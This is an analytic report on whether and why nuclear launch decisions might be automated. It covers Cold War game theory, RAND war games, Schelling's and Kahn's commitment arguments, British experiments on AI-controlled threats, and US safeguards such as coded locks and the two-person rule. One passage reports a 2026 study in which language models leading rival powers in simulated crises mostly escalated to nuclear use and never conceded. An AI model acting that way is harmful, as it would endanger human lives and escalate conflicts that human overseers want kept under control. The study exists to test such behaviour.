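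The rationalists distrusted human judgement in general, rather than particular people such as a disloyal general or a missile officer who might refuse to turn his key. Their remedy was usually advice, which a president can ignore. Their distrust is therefore a possible motive for automating nuclear decisions, but their writings about rationality are not evidence that anybody built a launch system for that reason.

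In *The historical contingency of rationality*, the historian Jeroen van Dongen (2014) doubts that fear of human weakness, or anything else in Erickson and colleagues' book, fully explains why these ideas succeeded. He complains that the book explains the decline of Cold War rationality much better than its rise, given how rarely the methods produced successful prescriptions. He suggests that officials may simply have liked the early conclusions. The physicist Niels Bohr argued for negotiation and openness about nuclear knowledge, and by 1950 he had lost all access to political leaders. Von Neumann chaired a committee that in 1954 recommended long-range nuclear missiles, and two years later President Eisenhower gave him a medal. Neither man could prove his case by deduction, so van Dongen thinks that what they recommended probably mattered more than how they reasoned. He offers this only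 as a hypothesis, and two careers can't establish it, but it is a reason not to take the strategists' own account of their influence at face value.

### What the rules left out

A game-theoretic actor ranks outcomes and chooses the act that leads to the best one it can get. The theory has no separate step for judging whether an act is wrong even if it works. It also leaves out the judgement that a rule does not fit the case, as when the early-warning radar at Thule registered the rising moon as a missile attack.

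The search for rules extended even to the behaviour of small groups. Robert Freed Bales, a social scientist at Harvard, put three or four people in a room full of recording equipment and had observers sort everything they said or did into twelve categories, from "Shows Solidarity" to "Shows Antagonism". He believed that every small group passed through the same phases of orientation, evaluation and control. Van Dongen reports that the Air Force contracted him to work at RAND on standardising its information processing, and that Bales thought his scheme could model air defence, from watching the skies to identifying aircraft and managing the response. SAGE divided these tasks between computers and operators.

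The political theorist S. M. Amadae thinks the most important omission was understanding. *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (Amadae 2018) sets out four conditions for a computable procedure. It consists of a finite list of precise instructions, it always gives the same result in a limited number of steps, a person could carry it out without a machine, and that person would not need to understand it. If rational choice is a procedure of this kind, nothing rational is lost when a command system replaces a president with a list of instructions. The Office of Technology Assessment's hypothetical scheme of advance instructions would fully satisfy such a theory.

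Amadae also argues that game theory pushed American strategy towards preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Strategists applied a puzzle called the Prisoner's Dilemma to the fear of surprise attack, with these outcomes:

| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | Security for both | American surrender, Soviet victory |
| **United States attacks** | American victory, Soviet surrender | Destruction for both |

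Suppose each side prefers victory to security, security to destruction, and destruction to surrender. If the Soviet Union holds back, the United States does better by attacking, since victory beats security. If the Soviet Union attacks, the United States again does better by attacking, since destruction beats surrender. The Soviet Union reasons the same way, so both attack and both are destroyed, although both would have preferred security.

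A threat to retaliate should change this result by making the consequences of attack too severe. But by the same reasoning, a rational victim would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so it is not credible. According to Amadae, strategists concluded that only a credible plan to prevail at every level of nuclear war could deter an attack. This war-fighting position was called "Nuclear Utilization Targeting Selection", the "NUTS" of her title. Most Americans believed that their country's policy was instead mutual assured destruction.

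The calculation in the table is correct, but its conclusion depends on the preferences assumed. A government that would rather have security than victory in a nuclear war has no reason to attack an opponent who is holding back, and one that would rather surrender than be destroyed has no reason to retaliate. Amadae observes that the preferences in the puzzle are those of an aggressor. She also acknowledges that Thomas Schelling, among the most influential theorists of nuclear threats, was fluent in game theory and still favoured smaller arsenals held only for deterrence, whereas Herman Kahn wanted the ability to win. Choosing between their policies therefore required a judgement about what states want, which the mathematics could not supply.

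Amadae's account of how long the influence lasted is also open to dispute. She reports that RAND's staff had become disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s, though the Pentagon went on to set up an agency for gaming simulations. On her reading, Erickson and colleagues think that mindless rationality has receded along with the fear of nuclear war. She replies that game theory and nuclear weapons are both more entrenched than ever, citing the theory's use in economics, law and biology. That use is good evidence of academic success, but much weaker evidence about who or what would decide on a launch.

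### Two games at RAND

In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND disagreed so strongly about judgement that they built rival simulations of world politics, both called the Cold War Game. Emery reconstructs the two games from notes, memoranda and later reports.

| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Each player stood for a centre of power, and together they managed 19 countries | Teams acted as the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe |
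| Moves | Fixed rules for trade, alliances, subversion and war | Anything the referees accepted as feasible |
| Information | Players could see one another's boards | Players made moves in secret through the referees, who could leak them or mislead the other side |
| Events outside anyone's control | No equivalent on record | A committee called "Nature" added famines, deaths and inventions |
| Length | About two weeks | From a few days to four weeks |
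| Result | Nuclear war more than once | No nuclear use in four rounds |

Helmer and Mood were among the designers of the mathematicians' game. They gave each country a simple economy with five commodities and tried to express everything that mattered in quantities players could manipulate. Helmer wanted political experts to supply data and help set up the model, but not to use their intuition once play had begun. The player would act as "something like an analogue computer", taking in stimuli and putting out strategic decisions. Helmer hoped that, if the model was good enough, the game's outcome would predict the consequences of a real American strategy.

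Hydrogen bombs had fixed effects in the game. When a country that had not yet been hit that year attacked one that had not been hit the year before, the target lost 50 per cent of its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its military strength, and had to put a quarter of its effective population into emergency service the following year. In one early round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by bombing each other, and a third player, representing an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both. The final round covered about two years of imaginary time and ended when atomic war broke out.

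RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous. They thought the game still depended on the mathematicians' judgement, which was now hidden in the choice of variables. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues designed a replacement and ran it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior diplomats joined RAND's specialists for the last round, which took up nearly all of the 13 team members' time for a month. Play was kept slow so that people could argue with the referees and each other. The American team found its unreliable French ally maddening, and players became increasingly aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill.

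Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison, another RAND researcher, wrote in 1958 that participants acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. People who had called for bold policies in print and accused Western leaders of timidity became just as cautious when they had to make the decisions.

Emery concludes that realism engaged the players' emotions, and through them their moral sense, though he found no explicit moral argument in the records of either game. The players' actual responsibility was the same in both games, because nobody held a real office or could deserve blame for imaginary deaths. If Emery is right, the design of the procedure changed only how responsible the players felt, which matters for the claim that machines weaken responsibility.

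We have good reason to be cautious about this, because only a few rounds took place and the evidence about the mathematicians' players is particularly poor. RAND recorded the entire two-week game in 1954 but no longer had a device that could play the recordings, so we don't know why the players used the bomb. Emery grants that they may not have taken the game seriously, or may have been testing its limits.

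The games also differed in more than realism. The social scientists' referees could reject or amend a move that ignored the constraints on a real government, and every team except the American one had to do what it thought its government would do. A Soviet team that opened with hydrogen bombs would have been playing its part badly, so some of the restraint came from the rules. The social scientists' game also included diplomats and regional specialists, while the other had only one political scientist.

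The most serious rival explanation is self-interest, which Emery admits is at least as plausible as ethics as a reason for holding back. He answers that self-interest should have produced restraint in both games. But this follows only if nuclear war was equally unattractive in both, and the mathematicians' table suggests that it wasn't. A country striking first could destroy half of its target's capital, while one striking back after being hit would apparently destroy only 30 per cent. A player who wanted to win therefore had a reason to strike first, even if he vividly imagined the victims.

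Other games support the social scientists' result from their four rounds. Their design spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department, and the political scientist Reid Pauly later examined 26 games of this type from 1958 to 1972. Emery reports that players used nuclear weapons in only two of them. Nearly 65 per cent of 77 participants in games at MIT described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". Yet Pauly found that experienced officials and strategists seldom said that nuclear weapons were immoral. They talked about deterrence, practicality and reputation, which fits the self-interest explanation rather better than Emery's. Emery replies that they may have kept moral objections to themselves because such objections sounded unprofessional.

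### The strategists' language

He takes this reply from Carol Cohn, who spent time among American nuclear strategists in the mid-1980s and described them in her 1987 article *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*. Cohn called their way of speaking "technostrategic" language. It was full of abstraction and euphemism, gave weapons human qualities, and had hardly any words for the people the weapons would kill. Men she found likeable and admirable chatted around the coffee pot about millions of deaths. Anyone who brought up human suffering seemed emotional, inexpert and off the subject.

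Her best example, in Emery's summary, is limited nuclear war. The idea depends on calm leaders who know exactly what size of weapon has hit them and where, and who reply with a measured attack. No such war has happened, so the strategists could check the idea only against their other ideas. Someone fluent in the language could find a mistake in the reasoning without asking whether frightened people with broken communications would behave that way.

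Cohn's observations of how people talked are not enough to show that the talk changed what they would do. The RAND games count somewhat against a strong version of her claim, because both groups of players used highly abstract language but only one went to nuclear war. People could also be distressed by the numbers they worked with. When Jim Lipp of RAND calculated that a hydrogen bomb used in Europe would kill nearly two million people even in the best of circumstances, he almost vomited and asked to leave the project. The language seems more likely to have kept such reactions out of meetings than to have prevented them.

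Language models, which learn from human writing, have now played crisis games in much the same language. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a random mechanism sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, uses the milder phrase "threatening nuclear strikes". Strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 per cent, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out war broke out three times, twice because of the random mechanism. In one of those cases GPT-5.2 had described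 its planned strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one, but the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not be the whole cause. Payne suggests that the models may lack human fear, or may have learned from Cold War texts that treat tactical weapons as usable. Neither explanation can be confirmed from the study, because no people played the same game, and its scenarios were, as Payne says, "deliberately artificial", with invented states and a winner to declare. The human players in the RAND mathematicians' games also went to nuclear war. However, Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more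 aggressive. Payne adds that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

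## How can giving up the choice to retaliate make a threat more believable?

A threat to retaliate is hard to believe if carrying it out would gain the victim nothing. According to Amadae, this problem led strategists to plan for winning a nuclear war. Herman Kahn raised it in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* (excerpted at length in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn*, 2010). Kahn thought that a president whose anger cooled for long enough would see that nothing could undo the damage, and that revenge might make less sense than making the best of things.

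How believable a threat is depends on what it is meant to protect. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody imagined Churchill up all night checking his calculations before he said that the British would fight on the beaches. Going to war with Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a policy decision, and threats of that kind are harder to make convincing. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, likewise distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from using strategic threats to deter very provocative acts elsewhere. The American promise to defend Europe relied on the second kind of deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall in *Out of the Loop* that Charles de Gaulle doubted this promise and asked whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris".

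### A game with two moves

A simple game shows how a machine might make a threat more believable. An attacker moves first and either attacks or holds back. If it attacks, the defender chooses whether to retaliate. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | +5 | −10 |
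| Attack with retaliation | −100 | −11 |

Retaliation costs the defender one point more than doing nothing, perhaps because the attacker would fire again.

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, from the last move. A defender under attack gets −11 if it retaliates and −10 if it does not, so it does not retaliate. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because attacking yields +5 and holding back yields 0. The defender ends with −10, although it had the means to make the attack ruinous for the attacker.

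Now suppose the defender has connected its missiles to a device that fires them automatically after an attack, and the attacker knows this. Attacking would now bring the attacker −100, so it holds back and both sides get 0. The defender is 10 points better off because it can no longer choose whether to retaliate. Strategists call this a commitment, meaning a step that removes or penalises one's own later choices so that others believe a threat or promise.

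The threat to retaliate is weak because the attacker expects the defender's leaders to stay sensible and hold back. The argument therefore involves distrust of people, but it does not depend on doubts about their loyalty, competence or nerve, or on anyone wanting to escape blame. The defender wants the machine for its effect on the attacker and hopes it will never fire. Whether it is moral to set it up is a separate question.

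All of this depends on the difference between −10 and −11. If the defender's leaders wanted revenge badly enough to rate retaliation at −9, they would retaliate of their own accord and the machine would add nothing. The attacker doesn't have to be sure of their feelings either. Let *p* be the chance, in the attacker's estimate, that the defender will retaliate. Attacking is then worth

5 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 5 − 105*p*

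which is negative whenever *p* is greater than 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. An attacker with these payoffs would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that a president who had just lost several cities would do nothing.

Few governments could be that sure, which considerably weakens the case for a machine as protection against direct attack. In a passage that Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn wrote that the existence of American power must give an enemy "some qualms", even if the enemy was reasonably certain that the United States would not rationally use it. He also thought that a small risk of utter destruction might deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage, whereas a small but certain punishment might work better on a criminal. A commitment to retaliate adds more when the attacker thinks retaliation is very unlikely, as it might for a limited attack on an ally.

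### What accidents cost

So far we have assumed that the machine works perfectly. To include accidents, we need yearly chances instead of a single decision that is certain to arise, because in most years no government is seriously considering a nuclear attack. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year without the machine and 0.2 per cent with it. Some risk remains with the machine because an enemy might doubt that it works or might attack by mistake. Suppose also that an accidental launch brings the defender a loss of 100, ten times the loss from an unanswered attack, because it provokes a full reply from an enemy whose forces are intact. Call the yearly chance of such an accident *a*.

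Expected yearly loss without the machine: 0.01 × 10 = 0.100

Expected yearly loss with the machine: 0.002 × 11 + 100 × *a* = 0.022 + 100*a*

The machine is worthwhile only if 0.022 + 100*a* is less than 0.100, so *a* must be less than 0.00078. That is a 0.078 per cent chance of an accident each year, or about one accident in 1,280 years.

This limit changes a lot with different guesses. If the chance of attack were ten times smaller both with and without the machine, the limit would fall to 0.0078 per cent. If an accident were only as bad as an unanswered attack, it would rise to 0.78 per cent. A government that feared attack more than accidents could therefore choose inputs that justified the machine, and opponents of the machine could use the same formula to reject it.

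Nobody knows the real inputs. No country has suffered a deliberate nuclear attack while it had nuclear weapons of its own, so there is no record from which to estimate the 1 per cent, and the reduction to 0.2 per cent is even more speculative. The accident rate depends on what would trigger the machine. The American warning network gave three serious false alarms between November 1979 and June 1980, so a device that fired on any one display would have failed the test by a wide margin. A device that fired only after nuclear explosions on home soil would not have been set off by any of the three, though it might have had faults of its own. Experience alone could hardly prove it safe enough, because engineers would have to run it for about 3,800 years without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate was below 0.078 per cent a year.

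Kahn reported asking people to make a similar choice between a force that no attack could disable but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and one that was secure against accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. According to Wohlstetter, most people chose the vulnerable force. This informal poll is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may not weigh the two dangers simply by multiplying the probability of each by the harm it would cause.

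This calculation also leaves out the enemy's reaction. Kahn warned that the Soviet Union was most likely to strike if it thought an American attack was coming, so a force that looked "trigger-happy" could cause the war it was meant to deter. A machine might reduce the chance of a planned attack while making an attack out of fear more likely.

### Schelling on binding oneself

The idea that giving up a choice can be an advantage is much older than missiles. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated it as a general feature of bargaining, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

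In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will not pay more than $16,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then paying $17,000 would cost him $22,000. That is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

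The trick can fail in several ways, and each has a nuclear equivalent. It is useless if the seller does not know about the bet. The seller may also pay the third person a modest sum to release the buyer. If the two are bargaining by post, the seller may already have made an equally binding commitment to take no less than $19,000 before the buyer's letter arrives. They then cannot make a sale, although both would have gained from one. If two governments committed themselves at the same moment to incompatible demands, each backed by an automatic launch, the result would be nuclear war.

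Schelling pointed out another difficulty when the threatened act is mutually destructive, which is that the threatener has no incentive to carry it out, either before the other side acts or afterwards. His only incentive is to bind himself beforehand, in the hope that he will never have to act. He might stake his reputation on the threat, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. He might also carry explosives that any assault would obviously set off. Schelling thought that this could deter an assailant much better than explosives the carrier could still control. He borrowed the legal term "last clear chance" to describe how the other party is left knowing that it has the last opportunity to avoid disaster.

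If the threat fails to prevent an attack, both sides would like to cancel it. As Schelling observed, it no longer has any deterrent value, and the commitment is the only remaining reason to carry it out. This creates a problem for anyone designing an automatic system. If the system had an off switch, its owner would have good reason to use it after an attack, and an enemy who suspected that the switch existed could doubt the threat again. Leaving out the switch makes the threat more believable, but it also means nobody could stop the machine if it started by mistake.

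### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling also described a weaker form of commitment, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Saying that one *may* retaliate is normally a poor threat, because it implies that one will still have a choice. The threat is better if the final decision is partly outside one's control. The uncertainty might come from an accident, a third party or "imperfection in the machinery of decision".

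A driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun can threaten to crash the car unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This threat is hard to believe if the driver only states it. But if the driver presses the accelerator to the floor, both are in immediate danger, whether or not the driver ever decides to crash. The hitchhiker now has a reason to give up the gun, and the driver must be willing to bear the risk until the hitchhiker does.

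Schelling thought that limited war in Europe worked in a similar way. Even if neither government would choose an all-out nuclear war, fighting between their armies made one more likely through panic, a false alarm or a misreading of the other side's intentions. He compared Western forces to a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of a general war rose as the enemy advanced. If a one-in-twenty risk failed to stop the enemy, the side making the threat would still have nineteen-to-one odds of escaping catastrophe. The threat would also remain believable after the enemy had ignored it once without disaster, because surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

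A government can't create this risk by announcing it. Schelling remarked that a country can't tell its enemy that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. The government has to do something that makes everyone a little less sure that events are under control, and how much less sure is a matter of judgement.

Schelling also analyses threats that may be carried out by accident. If the risk of an accident rises in proportion to the chance of retaliation, the best threat is the smallest one that deters. In the game above, the attacker holds back if the chance of retaliation is more than 1/21. A machine that responded at random to one attack in twenty would therefore deter as well as one that always responded, and on Schelling's assumption it would have a twentieth of the accident risk. But the margin is so small that if the attacker valued an unanswered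 attack at 6 instead of 5, attacking would be worth 0.7 and it would go ahead. A planner who did not know the enemy's values to within a point or so would want a larger threat, and would have to accept a higher risk of accident.

Critics have questioned where the chance in Schelling's account comes from. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, who observe that, unless somebody has built a doomsday machine, a leader must still consciously choose to use nuclear weapons. High alert and public threats may raise tensions, but a person who expects to lose everything by firing can still decline to fire. The false alarm of 3 June 1980 offers some support to both Schelling and his critics, since bomber crews started their engines without a decision at the top, but officers then cancelled the alert.

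This theory is in some tension with the engineering of warning systems. Borning treated the danger that two alerted forces might set each other off as a defect. Schelling agreed that one would generally want to minimize the risk of inadvertent war, but he thought some risk was unavoidable in a crisis and helped keep the Russians cautious.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn took automatic commitment to its extreme, mainly to show what was wrong with it. In a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn 2014), he asked readers to imagine that the United States could spend about $10 billion to build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. The device would sit perhaps thousands of feet underground, connected through a computer to hundreds of sensors across the country. It would go off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United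 States.

A variant, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, was meant to deter lesser provocations as well. Its computer would be well informed about world affairs, and the United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviets must not do. If the computer detected a violation, the machine would destroy the world. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine, and the two sides then to race to publish the first code. The codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine.

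Adding a second machine would also halve the highest acceptable accident rate for each machine, from 0.078 to 0.039 per cent a year. This assumes that both machines have the same accident rate and that an accident with either would mean a loss of 100 for the defender.

Kahn listed six properties a deterrent should have, which Wohlstetter reproduces: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is as frightening as anything could be, and Kahn granted that, coding errors aside, it looked like the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack. But it fails on control, and he wrote that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for a person to intervene. Two of the six properties conflict, since the more inexorable a response is, the less anyone can control it.

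Kahn thought that the device would be unacceptable even without the computer, if leaders could decide when to set it off, because no country would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He believed most decision-makers would rather surrender or run a large risk of surprise attack than buy one. Both superpowers were also fairly content with their position and had no need to gamble everything. Kahn had once been wary of discussing the idea in case some colonel issued a formal requirement for it, and he was surprised that everyone rejected it.

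Kahn was more worried about a less extreme arrangement, the Homicide Pact Machine, in which an attack would automatically lead each side to destroy the other. He noted that practical men found this more acceptable because the enemy's weapons would kill them instead of their own. He thought it dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. He was arguing against the widespread belief that any nuclear war must immediately become all-out, and he wanted leaders to have choices between surrender and annihilation. Schelling's argument shows how fewer choices can make a threat stronger before an attack, but Kahn was asking what happens if the attack comes anyway, when the missing choices might save many people.

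### A machine that nobody knows about

Schelling (1960) complained in the September issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that analysts were leaving accidental war to novelists. The best-known treatment of the subject is a comedy, Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which an American general goes mad and sends his bombers against the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has a doomsday machine that will go off automatically if the bombs fall and that nobody can disarm.

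The film's title character, a strategist who advises the President, explains why such a machine would be a perfect deterrent, then tells the ambassador that the whole point of it is lost "if you keep it a secret!" The ambassador replies that the Premier was going to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday and loves surprises (exchange quoted in the study guide Shmoop). The political scientist Dan Lindley uses the scene to teach that deterrence needs communication, since a threat cannot frighten anyone until someone makes it (Lindley 2009).

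In the two-move game, a secret machine does not change the attacker's calculation. The attacker still expects +5, attacks, and gets −100. The defender gets −11, one point less than if it had not built the machine, and has borne the risk of accidents without deterring the attack. The film is more realistic in that the secret has partly leaked. According to its opening narration, Western leaders have been hearing rumours of an ultimate weapon for more than a year. But nobody can learn from these rumours what the device is or what would trigger it, so nobody can adjust their behaviour to avoid setting it off.

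Publicizing the machine would not have solved everything because, as Shmoop notes, the machine takes no account of a rogue officer who attacks anyway. Deterrence has to influence whoever decides whether to attack. In the film, that is an officer who has gone mad, while the people who could weigh the consequences are trying to recall the bombers.

The joke provides a test for real systems. A government that builds an automatic response to make its threats believable should want the enemy to know about it. If the government hides the system, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, the system probably has another purpose as well, such as making sure that orders get through after the leaders are dead.

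### Testing the idea on members of Parliament

Experiments can partly test whether real people find automated threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three in Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces with missiles or strike aircraft. He mentions that Russia's warning systems could detect such an attack, but does not say how Russia would respond.

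Participants gave their views on this vague threat and then read a more explicit version. In it, Putin says that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crosses the line. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that artificial intelligence would launch the weapon automatically, with a computer making the final decision. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

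The first study had 800 members of the public, and about half read each version. For the second study, which had about 1,060 people, the researchers removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The original wording had probably exaggerated the contrast, since it reminded one group that Putin might hold back. In the third study, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in the milder wording, in random order.

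The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Significantly higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to back down | Higher; 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Higher, but not significant | Higher; about 9 points fewer supported crossing the line |
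| Expected chance of accidental use | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague threat, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Among the MPs, the expected chance of nuclear use rose only slightly, from 34.3 per cent to 38.5 per cent under Putin's control and 39.1 per cent under the computer's, but both increases were statistically significant.

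The results for the MPs do not fit the theory well. They were more willing to give way to the automated threat, as Schelling would predict, yet they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment tested neither suggestion. The effect is also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and with 117 people it could easily be different in another sample.

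Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague threat, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous and made people more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly strengthen any of these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong and had little room to grow. The researchers did not ask MPs these questions because the MPs' survey had to be short.

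In the scenario, Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons first to protect a conquest, whereas a Cold War retaliation machine would respond to a nuclear attack on its own country. Threats made to protect a conquest are usually thought less believable, so there was more doubt for automation to overcome, and perhaps it could make a bigger difference. The experiments therefore offer some support for the idea that removing human choice can strengthen a threat, but they cannot show how much more believable a threat to retaliate would become if the second strike were automatic.

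The scenario also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine's existence, whereas a real government would have to find out for itself. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), the researchers call their effects "modest" and admit that proving a machine exists would be extremely difficult. A state would be unlikely to show its enemy the source code, which might reveal a weakness. If automated threats work, a state without a machine also has a reason to claim it has one, because it would gain the advantage without the risk of accidents. Rivals may doubt the claim, too, because they know that leaders dislike giving up control of important decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim might be easier to believe from an autocrat known to distrust his own military.

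## Which people did the nuclear commands distrust, and what did machines do about it?

An autocrat who distrusts his officers has reason to want a machine that can fire nuclear weapons without them. American governments also distrusted some of their own people, but the devices they bought in response mostly made the weapons harder to fire.

Nuclear commands needed weapons that would always launch on a valid order (positive control) and never without one (negative control). The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more strictly than ordinary ones. A step that helps with one demand often makes another harder to meet, so we can infer a good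 deal about whom a government feared from the remedies it chose.

| Person | Fear | American remedy | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Fires without orders | Civilian custody of bomb cores; later, two-person launch | Rules backed by hardware |
| Anyone handling weapons | Is unstable, drunk or drugged | Psychological screening | Selection |
| Launch crew | Refuses a valid order | Drill and screening | Training and selection |
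| Ally | Seizes an American weapon | Coded locks | Machine |
| President | Hesitates | Pre-planned strike options | Rule |
| President | Is unfit and orders a war | None with clear legal force | None |

Distrust can lead a command to install locks, which stop people from acting, or automation, which acts when people will not or cannot. A lock leaves the decision with whoever holds the code, while an automatic launcher needs no human decision at the time. A faulty automatic launcher may also start a war, rather than just leaving a weapon useless as a jammed lock does. Most of the American devices were locks or worked like them.

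### Officers who might fire without orders

The earliest remedy was to keep the bomb's plutonium core away from the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman learned that a third bomb would be ready in about a week and ordered the military not to drop it without his express permission. The historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), says Truman expected soldiers to use any new weapon they had. Under Truman, armed civilian guards kept the cores in separate vaults. Early bombs opened at the front so that someone could insert the core before use. Later designs fixed the core to the explosives, which made this separation impossible, and President Eisenhower let the armed forces hold complete weapons.

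Launching Minuteman missiles required two officers. Each decoded the launch order, and the two compared results before turning their keys at the same moment. Each carried a pistol in case the other threatened him. An officer who shot his partner still could not launch alone, because he could not reach the second key in time.

The two-person rule also shows why "always" and "never" conflict. Suppose that one officer in 1,000 would fire without orders if he could, and that one in 100 would refuse a valid order. If a launch needs two officers who decide independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, because both would have to fire without orders. But either officer can now block a valid launch, so the chance of refusal nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.99 per cent. The gain is proportionally much larger than the loss, though it would shrink if one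 officer could persuade or frighten the other.

Bomber crews worked under a simpler rule. The National Security Archive describes a plan, approved by Eisenhower in 1958, that let nuclear-armed bombers take off in a crisis and circle at agreed points in the Arctic until they were ordered to attack or go home. The Air Force called this "Positive Control", a confusing name for a plan whose merit was that nobody attacked without an order. According to Carter, crews that heard nothing would turn back.

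### Allies who might take a weapon

The United States also kept nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries, sometimes with very few Americans present. Wellerstein says that at one base in Turkey, two Americans guarded the missiles and held the keys, so anyone who overpowered them could have made Turkey a nuclear power. President Kennedy therefore ordered that no weapon stay overseas without a lock. The first versions were little more than combination locks.

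A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. A soldier can guard or move the weapon but can't set it off without the code. This is about the clearest case of a machine that a government adopted because it distrusted people. The government can't have adopted it for speed, since a lock makes firing slower.

Locks and keys at home may have been less secure than they looked. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that he had worked out how to launch the missiles in his charge without authorisation. Rosenbaum's Slate article *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) gives the number of missiles as 200 in one place and 150 in another, and the claim rests on Blair's word.

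### Screening

A lock can't stop a drunk person who knows the code, so the armed forces also screened people through the Personnel Reliability Program, which withdrew certification to handle nuclear weapons from those who seemed unfit. In *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, the physician Herbert Abrams (1986) reports that 1,400 people lost their certification in a single year because of drug or alcohol abuse.

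This number includes only the people the programme caught. In one army missile battalion, a husband and wife who sold marijuana said that 125 others in the unit used it. Twenty-three of the 125 were in the reliability programme, and they stayed there because nobody had hard evidence against them. At another missile site, a company commander ignored a request for drug detection for three months, knowing that he was unlikely to get replacements. Abrams also cites a 1980 survey of more than 15,000 service members, in which 27 per cent had used drugs during the previous 30 days. The survey covered the armed forces as a whole, so it doesn't measure drug use among launch officers.

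Screening at the start of an assignment also could not detect harm that the work itself might later cause. A missile officer might spend up to a year of a four-year tour in an underground bunker, with little to do. A 1963 naval study quoted by Abrams found that the most dangerous situations had involved men who showed no sign of psychiatric trouble when first assigned to sensitive work.

### Crews that might refuse

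The Air Force also wanted to exclude people who might not fire. Rosenbaum concluded that its requirement on the "psychiatric consideration of human reliability" defined a sane officer as one who would kill 10 or 20 million people without asking questions. This is a hostile summary, but a threat to retaliate does depend on crews who will fire when ordered.

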